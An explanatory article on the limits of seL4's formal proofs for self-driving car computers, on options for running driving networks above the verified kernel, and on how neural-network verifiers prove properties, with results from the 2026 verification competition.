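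When Heiser's article appeared in March 2026, the mixed-criticality version had no completed proof, and he expected one in 2027. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* scheduled the proof about the C code for the third quarter of that year. Proofcraft finished early, announcing on 29 June 2026 that it had proved functional correctness for RISC-V. It will now port the proof to 64-bit Arm. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the Arm work was still going on in July, and the developers had found through these proofs several of the faults fixed in that release.

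The proof Proofcraft announced covers only functional correctness. It shows that the code handles budgets as the specification describes, but integrity, confidentiality and availability require separate proofs for this version.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must hold for the proofs to apply. The kernel contains about 340 lines of unproved assembly code, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to the hardware, and about 1,200 unproved lines that run only at start-up. The proofs assume that this code is correct, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that the hardware works as documented. They therefore don't cover a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the limiter's memory.

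The proof also assumes that devices write only to the memory they are meant to use. This matters especially in a car, where many devices write to memory directly without going through the processor. If a faulty driver gave a camera the wrong address, for example, the next frame could overwrite the limiter or even the kernel. Hardware called an IOMMU can confine each device to its own part of memory, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes the IOMMU into account. A carmaker therefore has to verify the driver of every such device or rely on an IOMMU whose set-up nobody has proved correct. Heiser's group was still working on a clean model for IOMMU support in September 2026.

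The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. Programs on the same processor share its caches, which are small, fast memories. A program can sometimes infer what another has been doing by measuring how quickly its own data loads. An intruder in the entertainment system might recover a secret key this way, which would threaten safety if the car uses that key to authenticate brake commands. To prevent such leaks, a kernel can use time protection, which means clearing or dividing the shared parts of the processor and making each switch between protected groups of programs take a fixed time. Some processors have no instructions for clearing all of the relevant parts. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with time protection?*, describes the proof of time protection for seL4 as still in progress.

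Even leaving timing aside, confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that run in fixed time slots, similar to those used in aircraft. Until June 2026, developers had to build a single schedule of slots into the kernel for the system's lifetime. Proofcraft then verified a more flexible scheme that would let a car, for example, use long slots while Linux starts up and shorter ones while driving.

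The proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. If several cores ran kernel code, two of them could change the same data at once, and the existing proofs don't account for this. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) therefore adds a footnote to the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel, limiting it to "only when running on a single core".

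Lewis's company, Proofcraft, is working on a multikernel, which runs a separate instance of seL4 on each core. Each instance can then perform one operation at a time, much as the existing proofs require. The Foundation's roadmap schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028.

These limits seem to matter in practice. The seL4 Foundation says nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a fault that let a program crash the kernel on Arm in configurations that combined several cores with virtual machines, which a car's main computer might well do. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports a fix for another crash, in the unverified support for virtual machines on x86 processors, that had affected every version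 from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0.

The latest release, 17.0.0, again mostly fixes faults in unverified versions and in code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of them. The Foundation's record comes from the kernel's own supporters, but they publish these faults in detail, and the faults occur where one would expect from the proofs.

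### The configuration a car would use

Each seL4 proof applies to a particular processor type and set of kernel options. A car's main computer would probably need a 64-bit multicore processor, virtual machines for existing Linux software, time budgets and an IOMMU. The table shows the status of the proofs after Proofcraft's announcements of June and August 2026.

| Property or feature | 64-bit Arm | 64-bit RISC-V |
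|---|---|---|
| C code follows the specification | proved | proved |
| Integrity | proved | proved |
| Confidentiality, except timing | proved, August 2026 | proved |
| Machine code follows the C code | no proof listed | proved |
| Virtual machines | included in the proofs | not yet in the main version |
| Time budgets | proof in progress | functional correctness proved, June 2026 |
| IOMMU | not covered | not covered |
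| Several cores | not covered | not covered |

The result for 64-bit Arm, which Proofcraft announced on August 21, matters most for cars because it completes the proofs of the three security properties on the processor that cars are more likely to use. The work had to cover virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, which processors use for numbers that aren't whole. Both leave data in the processor's registers. One program's data could still be there when the kernel switches to the next program, and the developers needed new proof techniques to show that it doesn't leak.

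No column describes a complete car computer, and a carmaker cannot combine proofs from different versions of the kernel. The Arm security proofs hold for the kernel without time budgets. Switching the budgets on gives a carmaker better control over timing, but the proofs won't cover that version until Proofcraft extends them. That version still shares much of its code with the verified one, and Heiser considers it far better than most alternatives, but he warns developers not to claim verification for an unverified platform or a modified kernel.

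The guarantees also depend on the chip. The newest NVIDIA chip listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* is the Tegra X2, from 2017. According to the Foundation's roadmap, verification support is now available for all Arm platforms, so a port to a newer chip should need less work from proof specialists than before. But someone still has to write the port, and the hardware assumptions apply to the new chip too.

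A carmaker could satisfy more of the proofs' conditions on a small second computer than on the main one. If this computer has a single core and runs only the limiter and the CAN driver, it doesn't need virtual machines or a multikernel, and it has few devices that could write to memory directly.

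## Running a learned driving system on a verified kernel

The braking limiter could run almost directly on seL4. A driving network needs much more software beneath it, and nearly all of that software is written for other operating systems. The network also needs an accelerator chip, whose maker supplies drivers for those same systems.

### What a driving network expects

seL4's proofs cover a single processor core, and the newest NVIDIA chip the kernel supports dates from 2017. The Chinese carmaker NIO's own driving chip, the Shenji NX9031, has 32 cores, memory that delivers 546 gigabytes a second, and an accelerator that can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The robotaxi companies Pony.ai and WeRide chose NVIDIA's newer Thor chip for their latest controllers, according to TechInsights' *2026 Beijing Auto Show* (2026).

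A program called an inference runtime connects the network to the accelerator. When the car starts, the runtime loads the trained weights, reserves memory for intermediate results and turns the network's layers into a list of jobs. For each camera frame, it passes these jobs to the accelerator's device driver and waits for the result. The runtime needs the operating system to provide files, threads and shared memory, usually through POSIX, a standard set of interfaces that Linux and QNX both offer.

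seL4 has no files and no POSIX. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, call it the "assembly language of operating systems" and blame this for its slow adoption. They note that several companies apparently abandoned their seL4 projects after a few years.

Cameras also produce a lot of data. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 frames a second, with 8 million pixels per frame and two bytes per pixel:

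8 × 30 × 8,000,000 × 2 bytes = 3.84 gigabytes a second

This would fill about 31 one-gigabit Ethernet links. To avoid copying so much data, cameras write their frames directly into memory, and programs pass each other a frame's location instead of the frame itself.

Developers often retrain and replace driving networks. Engineers building on seL4 usually fix the set of programs, memory regions and channels before the system starts, but the code inside a program can still change as long as its permissions stay the same. Heiser and colleagues replaced one component of a running system in 17 microseconds. A retrained network that uses the same cameras and output channel would fit this scheme, but one that needs another sensor would require a new system description. Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes control systems for energy and transport, has presented a way to update non-critical programs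 on seL4 without disturbing certified ones, according to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference abstracts.

### Linux in a virtual machine

The quickest way to give the network the software environment it needs is to run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. The network, runtime and accelerator driver can then stay largely unchanged. A program called a virtual-machine monitor handles the events that hardware would normally handle for Linux. In LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, each virtual machine has its own monitor, which is about 3,100 lines of code and cannot break the isolation of other programs.

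The trusted computing base then depends on which guarantee the engineers want. To guarantee that no fault in the driving software can overwrite the limiter, they must trust the kernel and the hardware that confines programs and devices, but not Linux. To guarantee that the limiter receives the braking request the network computed, they must also trust the runtime, the accelerator driver and Linux, with its tens of millions of lines of code. For example, a bug in Linux could change a request for hard braking to 0, which seL4 would then deliver unchanged.

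The earlier experiment with Boeing's helicopter was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. The engineers first put the existing Linux system into one virtual machine, then moved the camera software, which they trusted least, into a second one. Next, they rebuilt the critical functions as separate programs running directly on seL4, until only the camera software still needed Linux. The system worked after each stage, so they didn't have to replace all the software at once.

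The result, that attackers could not get beyond the camera's virtual machine, carries over only partly to a self-driving car. The helicopter could fly without its camera software, so the engineers could accept losing it to an attacker, but a car that drives by camera depends on that software. If an intruder takes over the virtual machine that runs the perception network, isolation protects the limiter, but the intruder controls which objects the planner receives.

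A later DARPA project, INSPECTA, has tested autonomy software on seL4. Collins Aerospace leads it as part of PROVERS, a programme that began in 2024 and aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. An abstract from the seL4 Summit (2025) describes how the team ran RapidEdge, the company's software for groups of cooperating drones, unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. They used hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real computer runs the real software while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and reacts to the commands. The software completed a simulated version of a mission that several drones had flown at a US Army event the year before.

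INSPECTA is good evidence that a team can move existing autonomy software onto seL4 without rewriting it. It provides little evidence about security, because this first integration left the software in one virtual machine, much like the first stage of HACMS. The team planned to divide the software among several virtual machines, move selected critical parts out of them and verify important properties. The seL4 Foundation's 2026 abstracts describe tools being developed for this work, including AI agents that help write and check components.

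A virtual machine also uses memory and adds delay. *Trustworthy Systems R&D Update* (Heiser, 2025) reports that a default Linux virtual machine for a single driver takes 106 mebibytes, although Heiser's group cut this to 15 for a storage driver. The memory hardly matters in a modern car, but Heiser and colleagues think the delay makes such virtual machines unsuitable for most performance-critical devices. A carmaker could reduce the delay by putting the neural network in the same virtual machine as the accelerator driver, but a fault in the driver could then corrupt the network.

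### A native set of services: NIO's SkyOS-M

Engineers can also write the missing operating-system services for seL4. NIO did this for SkyOS-M, one of four kernels in its vehicle operating system, SkyOS. Ning Qu, who runs NIO's platform software team, said at a 2024 conference that the project began in 2021 with two or three people and grew to about 40 (Qu 2024, *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*). SkyOS-M went into mass production in September 2024 in the L60, a car from NIO's ONVO brand.

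The team wrote separate servers for processes, time, devices, networking and files. It then added a layer that translates common POSIX calls into requests to these servers, so application developers could reuse existing software. These calls can be slow because the servers may have to exchange several messages, as the process and file servers do when a program maps a file into its memory.

Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy (2024), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, report that testing found around 3,000 defects. Only two were in the kernel, both in its unverified multicore code. This supports the case for verifying the kernel, but it also shows that the proofs cover only a small part of a working operating system.

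The NIO engineers titled one of their slides "No Formal Verification Yet". They rely on tests instead and run more than 6,000 every night. One important test scenario failed 40% of the time at first and later passed 1,000 runs in a row. A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of going undetected in that many runs. The engineers estimate that turning a prototype into a product is at least ten times harder than building the prototype.

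The trusted computing base is larger than with a single virtual machine because programs depend on shared servers. The process server manages processes and their memory, so a fault there could affect the limiter too. *Towards Dependable System Services* (Shen and Elkaduwe, 2025), a paper from NIO, describes how to restart a failed service while the rest of the system keeps running. For example, a new copy of a storage driver finds the unfinished requests in shared memory and retries them. In that design, though, the whole system resets if the process server fails. A reset may be tolerable in a computer that controls doors and lights, but it is much more dangerous in one that is steering.

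SkyOS-M does not seem to run NIO's driving AI. Qu describes its use in body control and lists an AI runtime and driving libraries among future considerations. A different kernel, SkyOS-R, can run most smart-driving functions, according to an interview with NIO's Wang Qiyan by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated by KrASIA (2024). ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) still describes separate kernels for small control systems and for driving.

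A driving network might nevertheless run above seL4 in some NIO cars. A NIO presentation on the seL4 website says the company's hypervisor, the program that hosts its virtual machines, is based on seL4 too. If NIO runs SkyOS-R on this hypervisor, the driving software runs inside a virtual machine, as Linux can, and correct driving still depends on all of SkyOS-R.

A carmaker may not be free to choose the kernel that runs beneath its neural network. Wang said that NVIDIA's requirements for software on its chips limit what NIO can do with SkyOS there. NIO avoids this on its own Shenji chip by writing all the underlying software itself, but few carmakers could afford to do that. According to ChinaEVHome, SkyOS as a whole took more than 23,000 person-months, or over 1,900 person-years, compared with 11 person-years for the first proof of seL4's C code.

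ROS 2, the middleware that Autoware uses, can also run on seL4 without Linux. The company Trusted Science and Technology is developing this for US Army ground vehicles in a project named ARSENAL. According to the seL4 Foundation, it has built one prototype in which ROS 2 runs on a reduced Linux and another in which it runs natively on seL4. The developers plan to move only essential functions, such as remote driving, to the native version. A port of Autoware would still need its neural networks and the accelerator they run on.

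### Small modules that engineers can verify one by one

LionsOS divides the operating system into much smaller pieces than SkyOS-M does. Each piece has one job and runs as a separate program. For example, four components handle an arriving network packet:

1. The network device writes the packet into memory, and the driver passes on its address. The driver itself cannot read the packet.
2. A program called a virtualiser reads the packet's header and decides which application should receive it.
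3. A copier puts the packet into that application's memory.
4. A library inside the application interprets the network protocol.

The protocol library is large and probably contains bugs, but those bugs can harm only the application that uses it. In a point-of-sale terminal running LionsOS, about 3,100 lines of operating-system code need to be trusted, while some 66,000 lines of libraries cannot break isolation.

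The LionsOS driver is small because a separate component handles sharing the device. For the network device on one Arm chip, Heiser and colleagues count 569 lines in the LionsOS driver and 4,775 in the Linux driver. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver less than 18 months after writing her first program. Heiser's 2026 slides give rounder figures of 400 and 3,000 lines, so the ratio depends on how the lines are counted.

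LionsOS outperformed Linux in a network test, even though the processor has to keep switching between its many small programs. On a single core, LionsOS handled the full gigabit a second of the network link with about a third of the processor to spare, while Linux reached its limit at about half that rate. LionsOS's designers ran this test, and it used network traffic, which is much lighter than the output of eight cameras.

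Verification of LionsOS is at an early stage. Its developers have proved one fast network driver correct using mostly automatic tools. They also use a model checker, which explores every state of a simplified model, to show that components cannot deadlock by waiting for one another. For *Evaluating programming languages for verified LionsOS components*, Zhewen Shen rewrote more than 20 components in Pancake, a language with a verified compiler. Rewriting a component in Pancake makes it easier to prove correct, but the proof must still be done separately.

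Engineers must also combine the proofs of separate components into one proof about the whole system, which Heiser called a challenge in May 2026. In March 2026, he and a colleague had received a grant to connect proofs about such components to seL4's specification.

A driver proof also needs a correct model of the device. In research Heiser cites, 38% of bugs in Linux drivers were violations of the device's rules, such as sending it a command at the wrong moment. Engineers at Galois verified an existing C driver for a network device, but they had to build the device model from a datasheet, and datasheets are often wrong. Heiser's group wants to derive such models from the chip's design files instead. Accelerator makers would have to share those files or produce the models themselves.

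For driving, the most important gap is support for hardware accelerators such as graphics chips. LionsOS supports graphics chips only for two-dimensional graphics, and only through a Linux driver in a virtual machine, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers*. Driver availability is clearly still a problem for self-driving cars, although Heiser said in September 2025 that it no longer was "for most embedded use". Support for video capture was still in progress at that time.

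Verifying a full accelerator driver with the methods used for seL4 would be expensive. The seL4 proof cost an estimated $350 per line of code, so a hypothetical 100,000-line driver would cost $35 million at the same rate. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, and the effort grew with the square of the specification's size, the cost would exceed $400 million. Automatic tools may reduce the cost a lot, but so far they work best on small, simple modules.

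The table compares the three routes, assuming that the limiter is a separate program outside any virtual machine.

| Route | Changes to the driving software | Trusted to keep the limiter isolated | Also trusted to deliver the network's output correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux in a virtual machine | few or none | kernel and device confinement | Linux, virtual-machine monitor, runtime, accelerator driver |
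| Native services | porting to the available POSIX calls | kernel, device confinement, process and device servers | other servers it uses, runtime, accelerator driver |
| Small modules | extensive porting | kernel, device confinement, modules the limiter uses | runtime, accelerator driver, any unproved module on the path |

The runtime and accelerator driver appear in every row of the last column. A carmaker could start with Linux in a virtual machine and move functions out of it one at a time, as the HACMS engineers did, but the accelerator software would probably be the last part moved.

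### Devices that write to memory

Cameras and accelerators use direct memory access, which bypasses the permissions that the kernel sets for programs. An IOMMU confines each device with a table that translates the addresses the device uses into physical memory addresses. It blocks access to any address that has no entry in the table.

For a driving network, engineers could set up the tables like this:

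| Device | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | nothing | frame buffers |
| Accelerator | frame buffers, network weights, working memory | working memory, results |

If a faulty device driver configures the accelerator to write its results over the limiter's stored value p, the IOMMU blocks the write because the accelerator's table has no entry for that memory. But the IOMMU can't detect a mistake within the permitted memory. If the driver gives the accelerator the address of an old frame there, the IOMMU allows the read and the network correctly analyses an out-of-date image of the street.

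Without an IOMMU, the LionsOS network driver could program its device to write packets anywhere in memory, even though the driver itself cannot read them. LionsOS still lacked IOMMU support on x86 processors in September 2025.

Proof can cover direct memory access when the device is simple. At the seL4 Summit, Gordon Stewart of Riverside Research presented a verified driver for a device that copies blocks of memory. The proof defines rules for how the device moves between states, such as copying and idle, and shows that the driver and device together always follow them. A neural network accelerator is much harder to describe this way because it has many more states and usually runs its own internal software.

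### Sharing the accelerator

The simplest arrangement is to give the whole accelerator to the virtual machine that runs the driving network. No other program can then disturb the network's calculations through the accelerator. But carmakers have reason to share it, because a chip that can run a driving network is expensive and other functions could use the spare capacity. In the interview that KrASIA translated, Wang said that NIO wants to pool its processors and accelerators and use virtualization to divide them among applications. NIO's active suspension already uses computing power from the driving chip.

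When several programs share an accelerator, their isolation depends on the accelerator's driver and internal software as well as on the kernel. Sharing can also make the driving network miss its deadline. Suppose a camera frame arrives every 100 milliseconds, and the network needs 60 milliseconds of accelerator time to process it before the next one arrives. If a voice assistant starts a 50-millisecond job just before a frame arrives, and the accelerator can't interrupt that job, the network finishes after 50 + 60 = 110 milliseconds, which is too late. seL4's time budgets don't prevent this because they limit only processor time. If the assistant had to split its work into 10-millisecond jobs, and the driving network went ahead of any job still waiting, the network would finish after at most 70 milliseconds.

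Machine learning has created a similar demand for accelerators in aircraft, and the German Aerospace Center is working on a way to share them. The proof-of-concept system described in its seL4 Summit abstract uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An extension to seL4's software handles requests from programs, while a separate circuit on the FPGA manages the accelerators there. The idea might suit cars, but today's large driving networks run on accelerators with fixed circuits, such as NVIDIA's.

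### Competition for caches and memory

Two programs can also slow each other down even when each has its own processor core and memory, because they usually share a cache and the connection to main memory. The accelerator uses that connection heavily.

The control loop from the earlier example needs 20 milliseconds of processor time and may use 80% of a core, so it finishes after 25 milliseconds. Suppose it spends 8 of the 20 milliseconds waiting for data from memory, and the driving network's memory traffic makes each wait three times as long. The loop then needs 12 + 3 × 8 = 36 milliseconds of processor time and finishes after 36 / 0.8 = 45 milliseconds. (These figures are invented.) The kernel has enforced every time budget correctly, but the loop gets less work done in the same processor time.

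Engineers can divide a shared cache by a method called cache colouring. The address of a piece of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the kernel can choose memory for two programs that never compete for the same part. The number of separate parts, or colours, is:

colours = cache size / (ways × page size)

The number of "ways" is the number of places in the cache where a given piece of data can go. A cache of 2 mebibytes with 16 ways and pages of 4 kibibytes has 32 colours. The kernel could reserve eight for the limiter and control loop and leave 24 for everything else. Heiser's group is adding colouring to seL4 to prevent programs from spying on one another through the cache, but colouring would also make the programs' timing more predictable.

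Cache colouring leaves the connection to main memory shared. To divide it, a system can count the data each core or device transfers in a short period and pause any that exceeds its share. Some chips have hardware for this. The limits have to cover the accelerator as well as the cores, but a strict limit slows the driving network, so engineers have to choose between a faster network and a tighter timing guarantee for the program that checks its commands.

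### Platforms with certificates instead of proofs

Carmakers usually avoid most of this work by buying a commercial platform. QNX is in more than 275 million cars, according to the seL4 Foundation's abstracts. Its safety version is certified to ASIL D, the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in road vehicles. NVIDIA announced in January 2025 that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had found that its DriveOS 6 met the same level.

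Such a certificate means that independent assessors have checked that the company wrote down safety requirements, traced each one to the code, analysed what could go wrong and tested the product thoroughly. It applies to particular versions and components, used within the limits of a safety manual. It does not show that the code meets its specification for every input, because reviewers and testers could all miss an error like the faulty subtraction in the limiter.

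QNX's safety certificate covers an operating system. DriveOS, which is also certified, is a larger package that includes NVIDIA's accelerator drivers and the software for running neural networks, so its assessment can cover the parts for which seL4 offers least. A carmaker still has to check which components the assessment covers and whether its own network uses only those.

ISO 26262 also covers random hardware faults, such as flipped bits, which seL4's proofs assume don't happen. But it mainly addresses malfunctions, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. An ISO 26262 certificate is therefore weak evidence that an intruder can't bypass the kernel's protections.

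A system can have both proofs and certification. Kry10 has written a safety manual for its seL4-based operating system as a step towards certified products, and Qu lists certification of core services among NIO's future plans. For now, a carmaker that wants both would probably run the driving network on a certified commercial platform and the limiter on a small computer running seL4. The verified kernel would then protect the limiter but not the network, whose output would depend on the commercial platform.

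### What isolation cannot do

Even if a carmaker solves all of these problems, the perception network could still miss the pedestrian carrying a mattress. Isolation keeps other software from corrupting the network's output, but it doesn't make that output correct.

Running a second copy of the network in another virtual machine wouldn't help either. It would protect against a crash in one copy, but two copies with the same weights, given the same frame, would miss the same pedestrian. A different network might detect the pedestrian, although networks trained on similar data can share blind spots. To show that a network will not miss the pedestrian, engineers have to prove something about the network itself.

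## How a property of a neural network is proved

Like the braking limiter's specification, a neural network's specification requires the output f(x) to lie in a safe set Y for every input x in a set X. Some researchers instead describe the unsafe outputs and prove that no input in X leads to one, as in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

For a perception network, X might contain every version of one camera frame in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 2 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Y would contain every output in which "pedestrian" gets the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness.

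A network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple function to every sum. Verification researchers most often study networks that use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Weighted sums alone would be easy to analyse because they are linear. Each ReLU adds a bend at zero, and thousands of them combine into a function with an enormous number of linear pieces.

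### Bounds for a network with two neurons

A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the specification requires an output of at most 0.6. For x up to 0.5, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output equals x. Above 0.5, the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is therefore [0, 0.5], and the property holds. A verifier needs a method that also works for networks with thousands of neurons.

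Bound propagation passes the whole input set through the network and computes limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest value, as the crude verifier did for the braking limiter:

- x is in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) is in [0, 1]
- x − 0.5 is in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) is in [0, 0.5]
- the difference is in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]

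Since 1 is more than 0.6, this doesn't prove the property. An output of 1 would require x to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second, but interval arithmetic doesn't record that both neurons receive the same x.

Linear bounds keep this connection by limiting each neuron with a straight-line function of the input. If a ReLU's input cannot change sign anywhere in X, the ReLU is stable and the verifier can replace it exactly. The first neuron is stable, since x is never negative, so it equals x. The second is unstable because its input z = x − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5. For an unstable ReLU whose input runs from l to u, the verifier uses two lines that enclose the bend:

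α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the bend. In the example, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.25, which equals 0.5x. With α = 1, the lower line is x − 0.5. Substituting these lines gives:

- f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5
- f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0

The result is the exact range, [0, 0.5], which proves the property.

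The upper bound over the whole input range is 1 − α/2. Setting α = 0 gives 1, the same bound as interval arithmetic, and the proof succeeds only if α is at least 0.8. In a large network, no single α suits every neuron, so the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

Other verifiers describe sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) recommends zonotopes as a good compromise between speed and precision. The usual zonotope method encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. In this example, both lines have slope 0.5 and the resulting range is [0, 0.75], which is tighter than the range from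 interval arithmetic but still too wide to prove the property.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately. Even interval arithmetic can prove the example if the verifier cuts the input range into ten pieces of width 0.1. For the piece from 0.7 to 0.8:

- ReLU(x) is in [0.7, 0.8]
- ReLU(x − 0.5) is in [0.2, 0.3]
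- f(x) is in [0.4, 0.6]

Each piece above 0.5 has an upper bound of 0.6, and each piece below has an upper bound of at most 0.5. This is just enough to prove a limit of 0.6, with no room for rounding errors. Pieces of width w give an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so proving a limit of 0.51 would take a hundred pieces instead of ten.

Branch and bound saves work by splitting only the cases that the verifier has not yet proved. If the verifier halves the range at 0.5, interval arithmetic proves the property on the left half without further splitting. The right half needs three more rounds of halving, into eight pieces of width 0.0625.

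| Method | Range found for f(x) | Proves f(x) ≤ 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.5, 1] | no |
| Zonotope with parallel lines | [0, 0.75] | no |
| Interval arithmetic on ten pieces | [0, 0.6] | yes, with no margin |
| Linear bounds with α = 1 | [0, 0.5] | yes |

Splitting the inputs works only when there are few of them. Cutting each input into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes for five inputs, but 10³⁰⁷² boxes for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. For images, verifiers usually split each unstable ReLU into two cases instead. In one case z is at most 0 and the ReLU gives 0, and in the other z is at least 0 and the ReLU gives z. In the example, the first case leaves f(x) = x with x at most 0.5, and the second leaves f(x) = 0.5. Neither case needs an approximation, because f is linear in both.

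With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, or more than a billion for 30 neurons. The method is practical only because good bounds settle many cases early. If the bounds prove the property after five splits, the verifier can skip the millions of cases that further splits would create.

### Exact solvers and the first aircraft proofs

Engineers can also translate the whole network into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, the constraints are linear inequalities and some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output y, gets a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

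- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 0, these inequalities force y to be 0, and if a is 1, they force y to equal z. In the example, the solver finds that the largest possible x − y is 0.5. Solvers usually start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then give y ≤ 0.5z + 0.25, which is the upper line from the linear bounds. The solver tightens this bound by branching on the switches, which means solving separately for a = 0 and a = 1.

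Satisfiability solvers look for a counterexample by assuming that certain neurons are on or off, checking whether any input fits, and backtracking when they reach a contradiction. NeuralSAT, a current verifier of this kind, also records the combination that caused each contradiction so that it can avoid that combination elsewhere in the search.

Guy Katz and colleagues made this approach well known in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. They used it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 experimental networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Reluplex's checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Researchers still use these networks to compare verifiers,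 but they are now too easy to test the limits of verification.

### Why a verifier can run out of time

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

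One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A ReLU network can represent it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The following neuron gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds:

ReLU(C − A − B)

A sum of such neurons counts the failed conditions. Inputs such as 0.5 must not count as solutions, so the network also computes a second sum, with this term for each variable:

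ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1)

The term is 0 when A is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Both sums can be 0 at once only if the conditions have a solution. A verifier that handled every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. The 2026 competition included problems built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the verifiers solved all 100 problems.

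Verifiers usually run with a time limit. A timeout means the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it is not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe. More time may not help much. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so doubling the time limit would let the verifier handle only one more.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The annual competition has grown quickly. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later, Ladner and colleagues report, 13 verifiers competed on 30 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The organisers ran all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost.

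The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. This slightly overstates what the field can do, because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the share is 91%. The solved problems include 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The organisers included a deliberately simple verifier for comparison. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. The proof count is low partly because benchmark designers removed problems that simple bounds could prove. Still, most of the extra computing in modern verifiers seems to go into proofs.

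The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the benchmarks.

| Task and network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification, residual network | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Object detection, reduced YOLOv2 | not given here | 66 | 0 | 6 |
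| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, by far the largest network, but some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change. A small set X leaves most ReLUs stable, so the verifier has few to split. Another benchmark isolates this effect with a tool called ReluSplitter, which makes a network harder to verify by increasing the number of unstable ReLUs without changing the function the network computes.

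The object detector is the closest of these networks to a car's perception system. For each problem, the verifier had to prove that the detector would still find the same object with at least one of its boxes after any permitted change to the image. Proving 66 of 72 such properties is a good result, but the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. A frame from the camera on He and Shi's vehicle, described earlier, has about 850 times as many pixels.

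The traffic-sign networks did much worse. No verifier proved any of their 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Their designers had reduced most weights to +1 or −1 so that the networks could run on cheap hardware. Two of the three networks still recognise more than 95% of German test signs correctly, so high accuracy on ordinary images doesn't ensure robustness to small changes.

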